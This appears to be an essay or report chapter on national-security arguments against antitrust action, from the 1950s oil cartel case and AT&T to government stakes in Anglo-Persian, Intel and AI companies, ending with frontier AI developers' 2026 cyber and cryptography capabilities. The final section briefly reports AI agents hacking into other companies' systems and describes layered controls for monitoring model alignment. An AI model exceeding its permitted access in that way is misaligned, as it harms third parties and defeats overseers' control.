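After Iran nationalized Anglo-Iranian's oil in 1951, the other large companies would not buy it. Howard Page of Exxon later denied that this was a boycott, saying that Exxon had not bought Iranian oil before and that buyers risked being sued for handling stolen property. *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, part of a Senate subcommittee report, accepts both points but adds that a company with concessions in other countries would not want to encourage nationalization.

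Iran's oil income collapsed, and American officials feared that the country would fall under Soviet influence. Secretary of State Dean Acheson wanted the American companies to help sell Iran's oil. In October 1952 he told other cabinet members that only the largest companies and Anglo-Iranian had enough tankers. Lovett, who had supported AT&T that March, called for "some action to get around the present obstacle" of the government's case.

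The National Security Council took up the dispute on 9 January 1953. *Security and International Issues Arising From the Current Situation in Petroleum*, a paper by the Departments of State, Defense, and the Interior, argued against prosecution. Europe could not manage without foreign oil, it argued, and the United States could not fight a major war without it. Only Venezuela and the Middle East could supply enough, and only American and British companies had the skill and capital to produce it there. The departments concluded that the companies were "for all practical purposes, instruments of our foreign policy". They warned that foreigners would treat an indictment as proof of guilt, which would help Soviet propaganda and encourage other countries to nationalize their oil. State and Defense recommended ending the grand jury investigation and limiting any further action to a civil suit,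 which might be settled without a trial. Interior took no position on this recommendation.

The Department of Justice's *The Grand Jury Investigation of the International Oil Cartel* answered that the cartel was itself a threat to national security:

- The companies made identical, collusive bids when the armed forces bought fuel abroad.
- At least three of them had overcharged an American foreign-aid agency by about $70 million in three years.
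- Their agreements discouraged drilling at home, where spare capacity was only 15 per cent of consumption.

The Justice Department also disputed the claim that a civil suit would be quieter and quicker. A grand jury meets in secret, and the department expected an indictment and trial to take twelve to fifteen months, compared with four to six years for a civil case. It called the cartel's agreements "private treaties" and argued that the government should make decisions about national security.

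The evidence that the case had done damage abroad was weak. The Departments of State, Defense and the Interior cited two articles from the Soviet news agency and one broadcast by Radio Baku, and they conceded that the reaction in the Middle Eastern press had not been highly significant. They had better evidence from Venezuela, where opposition parties were using the case to attack the government and the American embassy reported that the companies' public relations had suffered badly. The departments also admitted that dropping the case could make America look hypocritical.

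Two days after the meeting, Truman told the chief prosecutor, Leonard Emmerglick, that he was ending the criminal investigation "with great reluctance". Emmerglick recalled Truman saying that he was relying solely on the assurance of General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that national security required it. Truman's letter (1953) to the attorney general made ending the investigation conditional on the companies agreeing to produce the documents the grand jury had demanded. The government filed a civil suit in April. According to a State Department record, the secretary of state still believed the suit would seriously damage foreign relations unless the government conducted it with care.

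### Clearance for the Iranian consortium

In August 1953, the CIA secretly assisted a coup that overthrew Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadeq. The American and British governments then worked on a plan for a consortium of companies to jointly produce Iran's oil. The consortium's American members would almost certainly include companies the Justice Department was suing.

On 30 December Brownell, who was also handling the AT&T case, told the National Security Council (1953) that he thought its Iran policy violated antitrust law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 protected the companies while they discussed a plan, but carrying it out would almost certainly break the law. Brownell thought the administration would have to ask Congress for an exemption, and he expected members of Congress to use the request for political advantage.

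Brownell later gave the council a legal opinion that let the plan go ahead, with conditions. The State Department's April 1954 telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, shows how officials adjusted the terms to fit his opinion. The members could produce oil together, but each had to have "complete and unhampered control" over its share once the oil left Iran. The Justice Department preferred to limit restrictions on selling a stake in the consortium to one or two years, but Brownell would accept five if a prompt settlement depended on it.

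The companies also had to make room in the market for Iran's returning oil. One participant in talks with the State Department thought the companies should agree among themselves on how much to cut production in other countries. Officials noted that the Justice Department had not cleared such an agreement.

The consortium started work in the autumn of 1954, and five large American companies initially held a combined 40 per cent of it. According to the FTC's own history, the government gradually scaled back the civil case. The historian Burton Kaufman describes what remained as suits over marketing and pricing, which ended in consent decrees. The case had originally targeted joint production, but that was hard to challenge after the government had approved it in Iran.

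### Why the argument failed in 1981

The Justice Department's 1974 suit to break up the Bell System again raised the issue of AT&T's relationship with the military. In 1980 the Defense Department and the White House supported a bill that would have deregulated much of AT&T without breaking it up. AT&T's chairman said the bill made the lawsuit "obsolete". The House Judiciary Committee opposed the bill, and the full House never voted on it.

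The trial opened in January 1981, five days before Ronald Reagan became president. His defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted the case dropped because the military relied on AT&T's unified network to communicate in a crisis. His commerce secretary also tried to stop it. AT&T used the Defense Department's views in court as well. In August, in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981), Judge Greene considered whether a Defense Department document counted as an admission by the government.

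William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division, refused to drop the case. He promised to "litigate it to the eyeballs", as Time's *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases with AT&T and IBM* reported.

Baxter also had more freedom than Barnes had in 1955. His two superiors withdrew from the case because of conflicts of interest, according to History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement*. The attorney general, for example, had been a director of an AT&T subsidiary. Baxter therefore answered to the White House, and Reagan did not order him to stop. By then the government was presenting its evidence in open court, and Greene rejected AT&T's motion to dismiss.

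The 1956 settlement would also have been harder to repeat. In 1974 Congress passed the Tunney Act, partly because of what the House inquiry had found and partly because of a suspicious settlement with ITT in 1971. The Act requires a judge to decide whether an antitrust settlement is in the public interest. The company must also disclose its contacts with federal officials about the settlement, except those between its lawyers in the case and the Justice Department. The Act would not have stopped the government from dropping the case, so Baxter's refusal still mattered.

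The settlement dealt with the military's main concern more narrowly, by requiring the new regional companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. The military lost the convenience of ordering a complete long-distance circuit from one company. It is hard to tell whether defence suffered more seriously, because the divided network never faced the nuclear war that planners feared. But the contact requirement shows that the government could secure coordination without leaving one company in control of the whole system.

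### Testing the security argument

The strongest argument for leaving a dominant firm intact is that some defence work needs a very large organization that can keep secrets and deliver without interruption. Breaking up such a firm takes years, during which a foreign rival will keep advancing. Officials may also be unable to publish their best evidence, so a court that sees only the public record could underestimate the danger.

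Acheson had few alternatives in Iran because smaller companies could not move enough oil. But the Justice Department alleged that the cartel controlled the world's tankers. If so, the companies were indispensable partly because of the conduct under investigation, and sparing them for that reason would reward that conduct.

The record gives less support to AT&T's argument about continuity of supply. The company's lawyers first asked to delay the antitrust case until the end of the Korean War. The fighting stopped in July 1953, but the Defense Department was still writing on AT&T's behalf in November 1954. A temporary emergency could justify postponing the case but not keeping Western Electric in the Bell System permanently.

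Secrecy is a good reason for closed hearings, which a grand jury already provided in the oil case, but a weaker reason to accept a claim without checking it. Lovett did not check AT&T's claim about its staff, and Wilson signed a letter that AT&T had written. Truman's reliance on Bradley is easier to defend, since Bradley had no stake in the oil companies, but it left no reasoning for others to examine.

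The fear of a rival was best founded in Iran, which bordered the Soviet Union and was in political turmoil. That fear justified some arrangement to sell Iran's oil, but it did not require the government to let the companies fix prices elsewhere. Brownell treated the two as separate questions when he set conditions for the consortium.

### SpaceX and the cost of restraint

Marcuzzi and Terzi attribute America's tolerance of SpaceX to a similar fear, that restraining the company would help China. SpaceX launched nearly 80 per cent of the mass sent into orbit worldwide in 2025, and 94 per cent of the mass launched in the American market, although NASA had tried to preserve competition. China's main state-owned space company had 93 per cent of the Chinese market.

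One explanation for SpaceX's position is the economics of reusable rockets. A reusable rocket pays for itself only if it flies often, and outside customers did not want enough launches. SpaceX therefore created its own demand with Starlink, an internet network that needs thousands of satellites. Frequent launches lower SpaceX's costs, and Starlink's profits, about $4.4 billion in 2025, pay for further development.

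The launch share overstates how much other customers depend on SpaceX, because 72 per cent of its launches in 2025 carried its own Starlink satellites. If those launches carried about as much as the rest, SpaceX's share of everything else that reached orbit was closer to half. That is still dominant, and the government has few other options for some missions.

Marcuzzi and Terzi make a good case that the government has a motive for forbearance, but a motive alone does not show why officials acted. The 1950s files are more direct evidence of their reasons, since cabinet members wrote that they wanted to get around an antitrust case for the sake of security. The Bell case shows that a government can break up a firm its military relies on, even during the Cold War. It is an imperfect counterexample because no Soviet telephone company competed with AT&T for customers, while Chinese firms compete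 with American ones in space and AI.

Given these incentives, Marcuzzi and Terzi do not expect the United States to weaken SpaceX. They instead recommend reducing the government's dependence on it, for example by paying to keep other launch companies available. This would cost more in the short term but would be easier for officials to defend than a breakup.

### China and antitrust exemptions for AI

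AI companies and American officials have made similar arguments about China. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, arguing in part that they could weaken America's lead over China. In an executive order against such laws that December, President Trump also described AI as a race with foreign adversaries and said American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win it.

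The strength of this argument depends on the rule. A ban on training large models could make American developers lose their lead, but a duty to report accidents would hardly slow them. Security can also be a reason to act against a developer, as when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Competing AI developers might want to agree to slow down for safety, which raises a problem under antitrust law. In 2023 Anthropic asked the government to clarify which kinds of safety coordination the law already allows, a smaller request than an exemption.

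In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) suspects that the large developers have a commercial motive for wanting permission to coordinate. Customers can easily switch chatbots, so each company has to keep spending on better models before it has recovered the cost of the last one. The companies could avoid this by agreeing not to compete, but that would be plainly illegal and would help Chinese developers, whose freely downloadable models were only about four months behind in September 2026. He thinks the companies could use fear of superintelligence to win relief from both antitrust law and Chinese competition.

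Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, has a related worry about regulation. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) quotes him warning against "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy" and criticizing groups with ties to Anthropic and OpenAI that campaign for stricter rules. He also invests in defence technology, so he is not disinterested either.

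Doctorow shows that developers would profit from a truce, but a profitable agreement could still make AI safer. His point about switching also supports the case for coordination, and advocates of an exemption can fairly say that competition discourages caution. If customers leave as soon as a rival releases something better, a company that delays a model for extra testing will lose business, even if every company would prefer to test for longer.

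The Iranian consortium could be a model for a limited antitrust exemption. Developers could share test results and warnings about dangerous behaviour while still setting their own prices and selling separately. A joint delay is harder to permit because an agreement to hold back new models restricts supply. The production cuts that the Justice Department declined to clear in 1954 would have done the same. Congress could instead impose a delay on every developer in the country, so that the companies would need no private agreement. It would still have to decide what to do about Chinese models.

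## Government as shareholder, from Anglo-Persian Oil in 1914 to AI companies in 2026

A state that depends on a firm can buy part of it. Britain bought a stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP, in 1914 and sold its last large block of shares in 1987. The US government now owns part of the chipmaker Intel, and politicians and AI executives have proposed public stakes in AI developers.

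### Why the Navy wanted its own oil

Oil gives more heat than the same weight of coal. Warships that burned it could go faster and farther, refuel at sea and sail with fewer stokers. In 1912 the Royal Navy ordered a class of battleships that ran only on oil. Britain had plenty of coal but almost no oil, so these ships would depend on foreign wells and on the companies that controlled them.

Standard Oil's successors and Royal Dutch Shell dominated the oil trade. The Admiralty feared that they would overcharge the Navy. Shell was also 60 per cent Dutch, and officials worried that Germany could put pressure on the Netherlands in a war.

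Anglo-Persian was a British company short of money. It owned a concession that the businessman William D'Arcy had obtained from the Persian government in 1901. The concession allowed D'Arcy and his successors to look for oil in most of the country and sell it for sixty years. In return, the government would receive 16 per cent of their profits and a small payment in cash and shares. The company struck oil in 1908, then spent its capital on a pipeline and a refinery at Abadan. Charles Greenway, who ran the company, warned officials that without help it might have to join Shell. The warning suited Greenway, who wanted government money, but the Admiralty had similar fears of its own.

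### The purchase of 1914

The two sides signed an agreement in May 1914, on these terms:

- The government would invest about £2.2 million, nearly all of it in ordinary shares, which gave it a majority of the votes.
- It would appoint two directors, who could veto any decision of the board.
- In a separate letter, the Treasury promised to use the veto only on large questions, such as foreign and military policy or a sale of the company, and to stay out of ordinary business.
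- The company would supply the Navy with fuel oil for twenty years, at a price that would fall if profits rose.

Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Navy, defended the plan in the Commons on 17 June. According to a cabled report in Papers Past's *Persian Oilfields*, he said the concession covered an area as large as France and Germany. He argued that the purchase would keep Shell from swallowing the company and let the government control the price of its fuel. Oil had almost doubled in price since he took office in 1911. He also said that Trinidad and Egypt could not meet the Navy's needs and that Scottish shale would take many years to develop, as Papers Past's *Oil for the Navy* reports.

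Critics asked how Britain would defend wells and a pipeline so far from the sea. One answer was that local people would have a financial interest in protecting the pipes. Others feared trouble with Russia, which dominated northern Persia, but the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, expected no effect on relations (The Spectator, 1914). Some suspected that taxpayers would rescue the company's earlier backers, who had advanced money to pay its preference dividends. Ministers replied that the backers would get this money back only from future profits (Hansard, 1914).

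The Commons approved the plan by 254 votes to 18, but MPs continued to question it. According to Hansard, an MP named Gretton complained in July that one of the most important wells, which ministers had used to promote the investment, now lay in Turkish territory. The bill passed its committee stage on 4 August, the day Britain declared war on Germany.

### Supply, profits and control

The investment helped the Navy less in the First World War than Churchill had hoped. Hansard's *Persian Oil Fields* records that he told MPs deliveries would rise over three years. By late 1916, Anglo-Persian was supplying about a fifth of the Navy's oil, and most of the rest came from the companies the Admiralty had wanted to avoid depending on. When German submarines sank tankers in 1917, Britain had to ask the United States for help. Persian oil became much more important after the war.

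The purchase also drew Britain further into the region. In June 1914 a minister said that Britain did not plan to send troops to defend a proposed pipeline through Turkish territory (Hansard (1914)). That November, British and Indian troops landed at the head of the Persian Gulf, partly to protect the refinery at Abadan. Britain would probably have fought the Ottoman Empire there anyway, but it now had its own property to defend.

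Britain's 1914 purchase of shares in Anglo-Persian Oil was a great success as an investment. Churchill wrote in the 1920s that the profits might one day cover the cost of all the warships Britain had begun in the three years before the First World War.

The government's shareholding in Anglo-Persian Oil gave ministers little control. The government's directors never used their veto, and the company's managers set prices, handled labour relations and negotiated with Persia largely on their own. In 1946 the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, complained that everything the company did affected Britain's relations with Iran, as Persia was now called, but that the government's large holding gave him no influence over it. The Treasury's letter had protected the company from political meddling, but had also made it hard for ministers to correct a commercial policy before it became a diplomatic crisis.

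### The dispute with Iran

Iran had reason to see the company and the British state as one opponent. Concessions of this kind gave foreign companies exclusive rights over a country's land. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that this challenged the idea that a state controls its own territory. Britain also owned most of the company that held Iran's concession.

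The two sides argued for years over how to calculate the 16 per cent. During the Depression, Iran's income from the concession fell from about £1.3 million for 1930 to £307,000 for 1931. In 1932 Iran's ruler, Reza Shah, cancelled the concession, and the British government took the dispute to the League of Nations. Under a new agreement in 1933, Iran received a fixed royalty on each ton of oil and a share of the dividends, and the company gave up most of the concession area. But the agreement moved the concession's end date from 1961 to 1993.

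The new formula created another conflict. After the Second World War the British government asked companies to limit dividends to fight inflation. This reduced Iran's income from the company, which depended partly on dividends. British taxes also came out of the company's profits. From 1945 to 1950 the company earned about £250 million and paid Iran about £90 million in royalties, less than it paid Britain in tax.

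In 1949 the company offered Iran higher royalties, but a parliamentary committee led by Mohammad Mossadeq rejected the offer as too small. In December 1950 the American companies in Saudi Arabia agreed to split their profits equally with the Saudi government, which made the British terms look even worse. Iran's parliament voted to nationalize the oil industry in March 1951, and Mossadeq became prime minister the following month.

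The British government objected to losing control of the oil, though it could hardly object to nationalization in principle, because it had just nationalized its own coal mines and railways. Ministers considered seizing Abadan by force but gave up the idea when President Truman opposed it. They imposed economic sanctions and supported the company's threats to sue anyone who bought Iranian oil.

Britain also sued Iran at the International Court of Justice, arguing that the 1933 agreement was both a contract with the company and, in effect, a treaty between the two governments. In 1952 the court ruled that it had no jurisdiction. It held that the agreement was only a contract between Iran and a foreign company, and that Britain was not a party to it, even though the British government was the company's majority shareholder.

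British intelligence was already trying to remove Mossadeq when Iran expelled Britain's diplomats in late 1952. The British then took their plan to the CIA, and the two agencies helped to overthrow him in August 1953. After American officials resolved the antitrust problem, a consortium took over Iran's oil in 1954. Anglo-Iranian, which had lost its monopoly, received 40 per cent of the consortium and compensation for the rest.

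Britain would have had strong reasons to resist nationalization even if it had owned no shares. Abadan was the largest refinery in the world, its oil saved Britain from spending scarce dollars, and the Navy still needed fuel. The United States also protected the big American oil companies, though it owned none of them. But the shares and taxes gave the Treasury a direct interest in paying Iran less, and they made it hard for Britain to mediate neutrally between Iran and the company. Iranians, who were hurt most, had no vote in Britain and no say in how it used its shares.

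### The sale of the shares

Britain began to sell its BP shares in 1977, when a Labour government short of money raised £564 million. Margaret Thatcher's governments sold the rest in stages, ending with a sale of about £7 billion in October 1987, just as stock markets crashed. The Kuwaiti government's investment office then bought more than a fifth of BP. Britain's competition authority decided that the holding could harm the public interest, because Kuwait was an oil producer whose interests might conflict with BP's, and the government made Kuwait cut it to 9.9 per cent.

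### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9 per cent of Intel, also without a seat on the board. Intel announced that the government would pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares. The money came from unpaid grants to Intel that Congress had funded to support American chipmaking and secure chips for the military, so the government in effect turned a subsidy into an investment. It also gave up its rights to reclaim $2.2 billion in earlier grants and to share in the profits from them.

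The government promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so its stake gives it little power over management. The stake strengthens management relative to other stockholders, because nearly a tenth of the votes now usually go to the board's side. Intel warned in a filing that the government's holding reduces other stockholders' voting and governance rights, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*.

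The deal does give Intel a reason not to sell its factories. If its stake in the business that makes chips for customers falls below 51 per cent, the government can buy another 5 per cent of Intel's shares at $20 each, which would dilute the other shareholders if the market price is higher.

By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), though other chip stocks had also risen sharply. By contrast, the government lost roughly $10 billion on its rescue of General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

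### Proposals for AI companies

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, first suggested government stakes in AI companies to the Trump administration in early 2025. OpenAI made a public proposal on 6 April 2026 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a policy paper that called for a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen a share in the growth that AI produces. The paper describes its ideas as "early and exploratory".

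Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June, when he introduced a bill that would make the largest AI companies hand over half of their stock to a public fund. This one-time tax would apply to every company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue. Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI business from the rest of the company within ninety days, and the public would own half of the AI business. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year.

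Seven commissioners would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also promised the government equal representation on each company's board, but the summary does not mention board seats.

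President Trump liked part of the idea. On 5 June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", that the public might receive dividends, and that he expected to meet AI companies the following week. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, links Trump's change of tone to growing hostility to AI among his supporters. Trump named no percentage and did not say who would vote the shares.

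In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, according to *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* (Tom's Hardware). Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents an annual dividend. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal would probably need an Act of Congress.

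No such fund existed by late October. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, expected some state pension funds to profit well before any of these proposals took effect, because they had already invested in AI companies. Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) noted in June.

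### Income, veto and control

A public stake can give a government income, a veto or control, and the proposals differ mainly in which of these they offer. A stake held for income pays dividends or can be sold at a profit. A veto lets the government block certain decisions. The Trump administration obtained one through a "golden share" in U.S. Steel when it approved the company's sale to a Japanese firm. Control lets the government choose the directors, and through them the managers.

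| Stake | Size | Power over the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Persian, 1914 | A majority, for about £2.2 million | Control on paper; a veto it promised to use rarely | Sold, mostly between 1977 and 1987 |
| Intel, August 2025 | 9.9 per cent, for $8.9 billion | Almost none; votes with the board on most matters | Agreed |
| Trump's "partnership", June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Under discussion in June |
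| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | 50 per cent | Half the votes; board seats promised in his article | Introduced, not passed |
| OpenAI's reported offer, July 2026 | 5 per cent, worth about $42.6 billion | None reported | Early talks |

A government with half the votes would often control the company. The other shareholders could block it only if they all voted together, which is unlikely when they are numerous and divided.

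A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion, would give each American about $6 a year if the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value annually, as Sanders's would. A fund with shares in every leading developer would pay more, but the payments would still be small compared with the public's other interests in how AI develops. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked more like a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

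The timing added to that suspicion. OpenAI had delayed the full release of a new model at the government's request less than a week before the report, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anglo-Persian had also asked for government investment when it needed help. Both companies had more to gain from the state's goodwill than from a passive investor's money, though such a motive does not make a deal bad for the public.

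### When the regulator is also an owner

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders support a public share in AI's profits but oppose taking it as stock. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they argue that a government that owns AI companies will want their value to rise, which would give it a reason to weaken regulation, discourage competitors and promote AI even where it is a poor fit. Schneier and Sanders suspect that AI executives are open to the idea because they expect favourable policies in return.

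The larger the government's stake, the stronger this incentive would be. If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10 per cent, a government with 5 per cent of OpenAI would lose about $4 billion, which is tiny beside the federal budget. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and its annual payment to each person would fall by about $100. A president would find the fund's loss much harder to ignore, especially before an election.

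Schneier and his co-author cite Norway, whose public fund owns shares in oil companies but has not made them greener. This is weak evidence about the effects of shareholding, because Norway also earns money from oil through taxes and its own production. Britain's stake in the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company fits their argument better, although the British government also received both dividends and taxes.

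They would instead tax AI companies, for example on the energy their data centres use, and have governments build public AI models that compete with private ones. A tax does not remove the conflict, since a government that relies on the revenue will still want the industry to grow. But the government collects the tax from whichever companies are in the market, so it has less reason to protect existing ones from newcomers.

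Supporters of public funds answer that independent managers can keep ownership separate from regulation. Winston Ma (2026), in *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, argues that well-designed funds in several countries show how to do this. An article from the Hoover Institution agrees that limiting political interference is the central challenge, but expresses more doubt that governments will manage it. Sanders's fund would be hard to insulate from politics because its purpose is partly political. The commissioners are supposed to use their votes to protect workers and public safety. If they did this well, they might reduce the companies' profits and the dividend that voters had come to expect.

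The conflict could extend abroad. If a foreign government taxed American AI companies or restricted their models, a US government that owned half of them would have a financial reason to retaliate. In 1951, Iran faced both a company and the government that owned a stake in it. AI companies do not need access to another country's wells, however, so foreign governments could replace them with other suppliers more easily than Britain could replace Abadan.

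### Bailouts, rival boards and state control

Another objection is that a stake would lead to a bailout. OpenAI projected internally that it would lose $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, and Lichtenberg calls a public stake in companies that lose so much "a bailout in a blazer". The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* compares the danger to 2008, when governments rescued banks they could not let fail.

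Owning shares in a company gives a government an extra reason to rescue it later, although accepting donated shares is not a bailout, because the company receives no money for them. Sanders's bill would forbid the fund from bailing out AI companies, but a later Congress could still pay for a rescue from general revenue. His office claims that if AI stocks fall, the companies will bear the losses, not the government. Taxpayers would not lose invested money, since they would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and people who relied on its payments would receive less.

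A fund that owned half of every leading developer would give competitors a common owner, a problem familiar from the Standard Oil trust. American Action Forum's *AI* points out that American law forbids one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. The government could appoint a different person to each board, but they would all represent the same owner. Common ownership might make it easier for the companies to coordinate on safety, and also to stop competing on price.

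David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, raised a more basic objection when he warned that public ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" (Jason Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). He thinks a government that controlled AI could use it to conduct mass surveillance, impose approved opinions and make benefits depend on good behaviour. His objection hardly applies to a stake with no votes, but it is a serious one to Sanders's bill, because the president would nominate the people who vote the government's shares, and those votes could let an administration influence what the models do.

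The government can also control AI companies without owning shares in them. In June 2026 it used export controls to keep two Anthropic models offline for most of the month, according to Tom's Hardware. Selling every share would not remove that power, so guarding against political control of AI also requires legal limits on what officials can order companies to do.

Anthropic said only that it was not involved in talks about giving the government equity, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI*, though some accounts describe it as having refused to discuss a stake. Anthropic had earlier suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI as one possible policy. Google and Meta had not agreed to take part either. If only OpenAI gave up shares, the government would profit when OpenAI beat its competitors, while still deciding when each company could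 release its models.

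## What frontier AI developers can and cannot do in 2026

Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no territory and cannot tax people or put them on trial. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, still compares them with the East India Company in ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026). The Company had an army of about 260,000 men, who swore their oath to it rather than to the Crown. Mukunda admits that no AI company has anything similar, but he points out that world leaders treated executives from the three developers as peers at the 2026 G7 summit in France.

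| Function of government | East India Company | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Its own army and warships | No soldiers, but models that can break into computer systems |
| Taxation | The taxes of Bengal and other provinces | None |
| Law and courts | Civil and criminal courts | No courts; rules for their own models |
| Money | Mints | None |
| Diplomacy | War and peace with Asian rulers | No treaties; invitations to summits |
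| Essential service | Loans and payments to the Treasury | Early knowledge of flaws in software and encryption |

The developers' power lies mostly in computer security and in setting the rules for their own industry.

### Choosing who gets a powerful model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at exploiting flaws in software, but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic gave selected organizations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among these organizations.

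OpenAI soon limited a cybersecurity model of its own to a few partners, TPI Media Group reported. In September it said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. Only trusted testers would get access to its strongest cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Anthropic decided which banks and manufacturers could use the model early to check their defences, and no law governed its choice. A bank that Anthropic left out would still benefit when Apple or Cisco repaired a product it used, so the restriction did not benefit only the chosen firms. Selling the model to everyone would also have helped attackers.

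This control was incomplete and did not last long. Miller reports that a small group of unauthorized users got access to Mythos. The research group Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

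### The weaknesses in encryption

Governments have long treated code-breaking as a job for the state. In 2026 AI developers became good enough at it to alarm the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes for the United States and helps protect American ones.

The first published results did not affect any system in service. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked only on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher.

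Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported later, more serious findings in a joint statement on 5 December. They said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American post-quantum cryptography standards, which rely on different mathematics. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the developers had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

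The NSA had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt this cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to a New York Times report relayed in Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The agency made the request some weeks before the report appeared. VandeHei adds that intelligence officials feared China might steal the results.

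Accounts differ on how the companies responded. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention a pause in their statement, and VandeHei was unsure whether every developer had agreed to one. Reuters then reported that all three had. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays Reuters' account that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's nearly stopped in November. OpenAI and Anthropic's statement also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The reports and the statement may both be accurate, because a company can accept a temporary request and still oppose a permanent rule.

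The NSA is considering restrictions on AI code-breaking work. It could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and restrict commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. It could also demand to see important findings first. The headline of Constantin (2026), *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". If a foreign laboratory can find the same flaws, American restrictions can only delay their discovery. That delay is still useful because it gives defenders time to move to the post-quantum standards, which are the known remedy. But the restrictions would also make it harder to test new standards, which cryptographers do by attacking them.

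For at least some weeks, a few companies knew about flaws in systems that almost everyone uses, and they worked out with the government what to tell the public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that on 2 December the NSA called for faster encryption upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies. This is close to what Susan Strange meant by structural power, because the companies' discoveries changed the government's advice to the whole country without the companies threatening anyone. It is harder to say whether the companies have overtaken the NSA at code-breaking, because the agency keeps its best methods secret.

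The government also has more control over developers than its public rules suggest. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and mostly approves of it. His sources are unnamed, and outsiders cannot check whether the agency stops the right models or treats competing companies alike, because the process is secret.

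### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page agreement at the White House. The executives represented OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text, under which each company should have four layers of control:

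- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and keep it from hacking into systems.
- An internal team that checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports.

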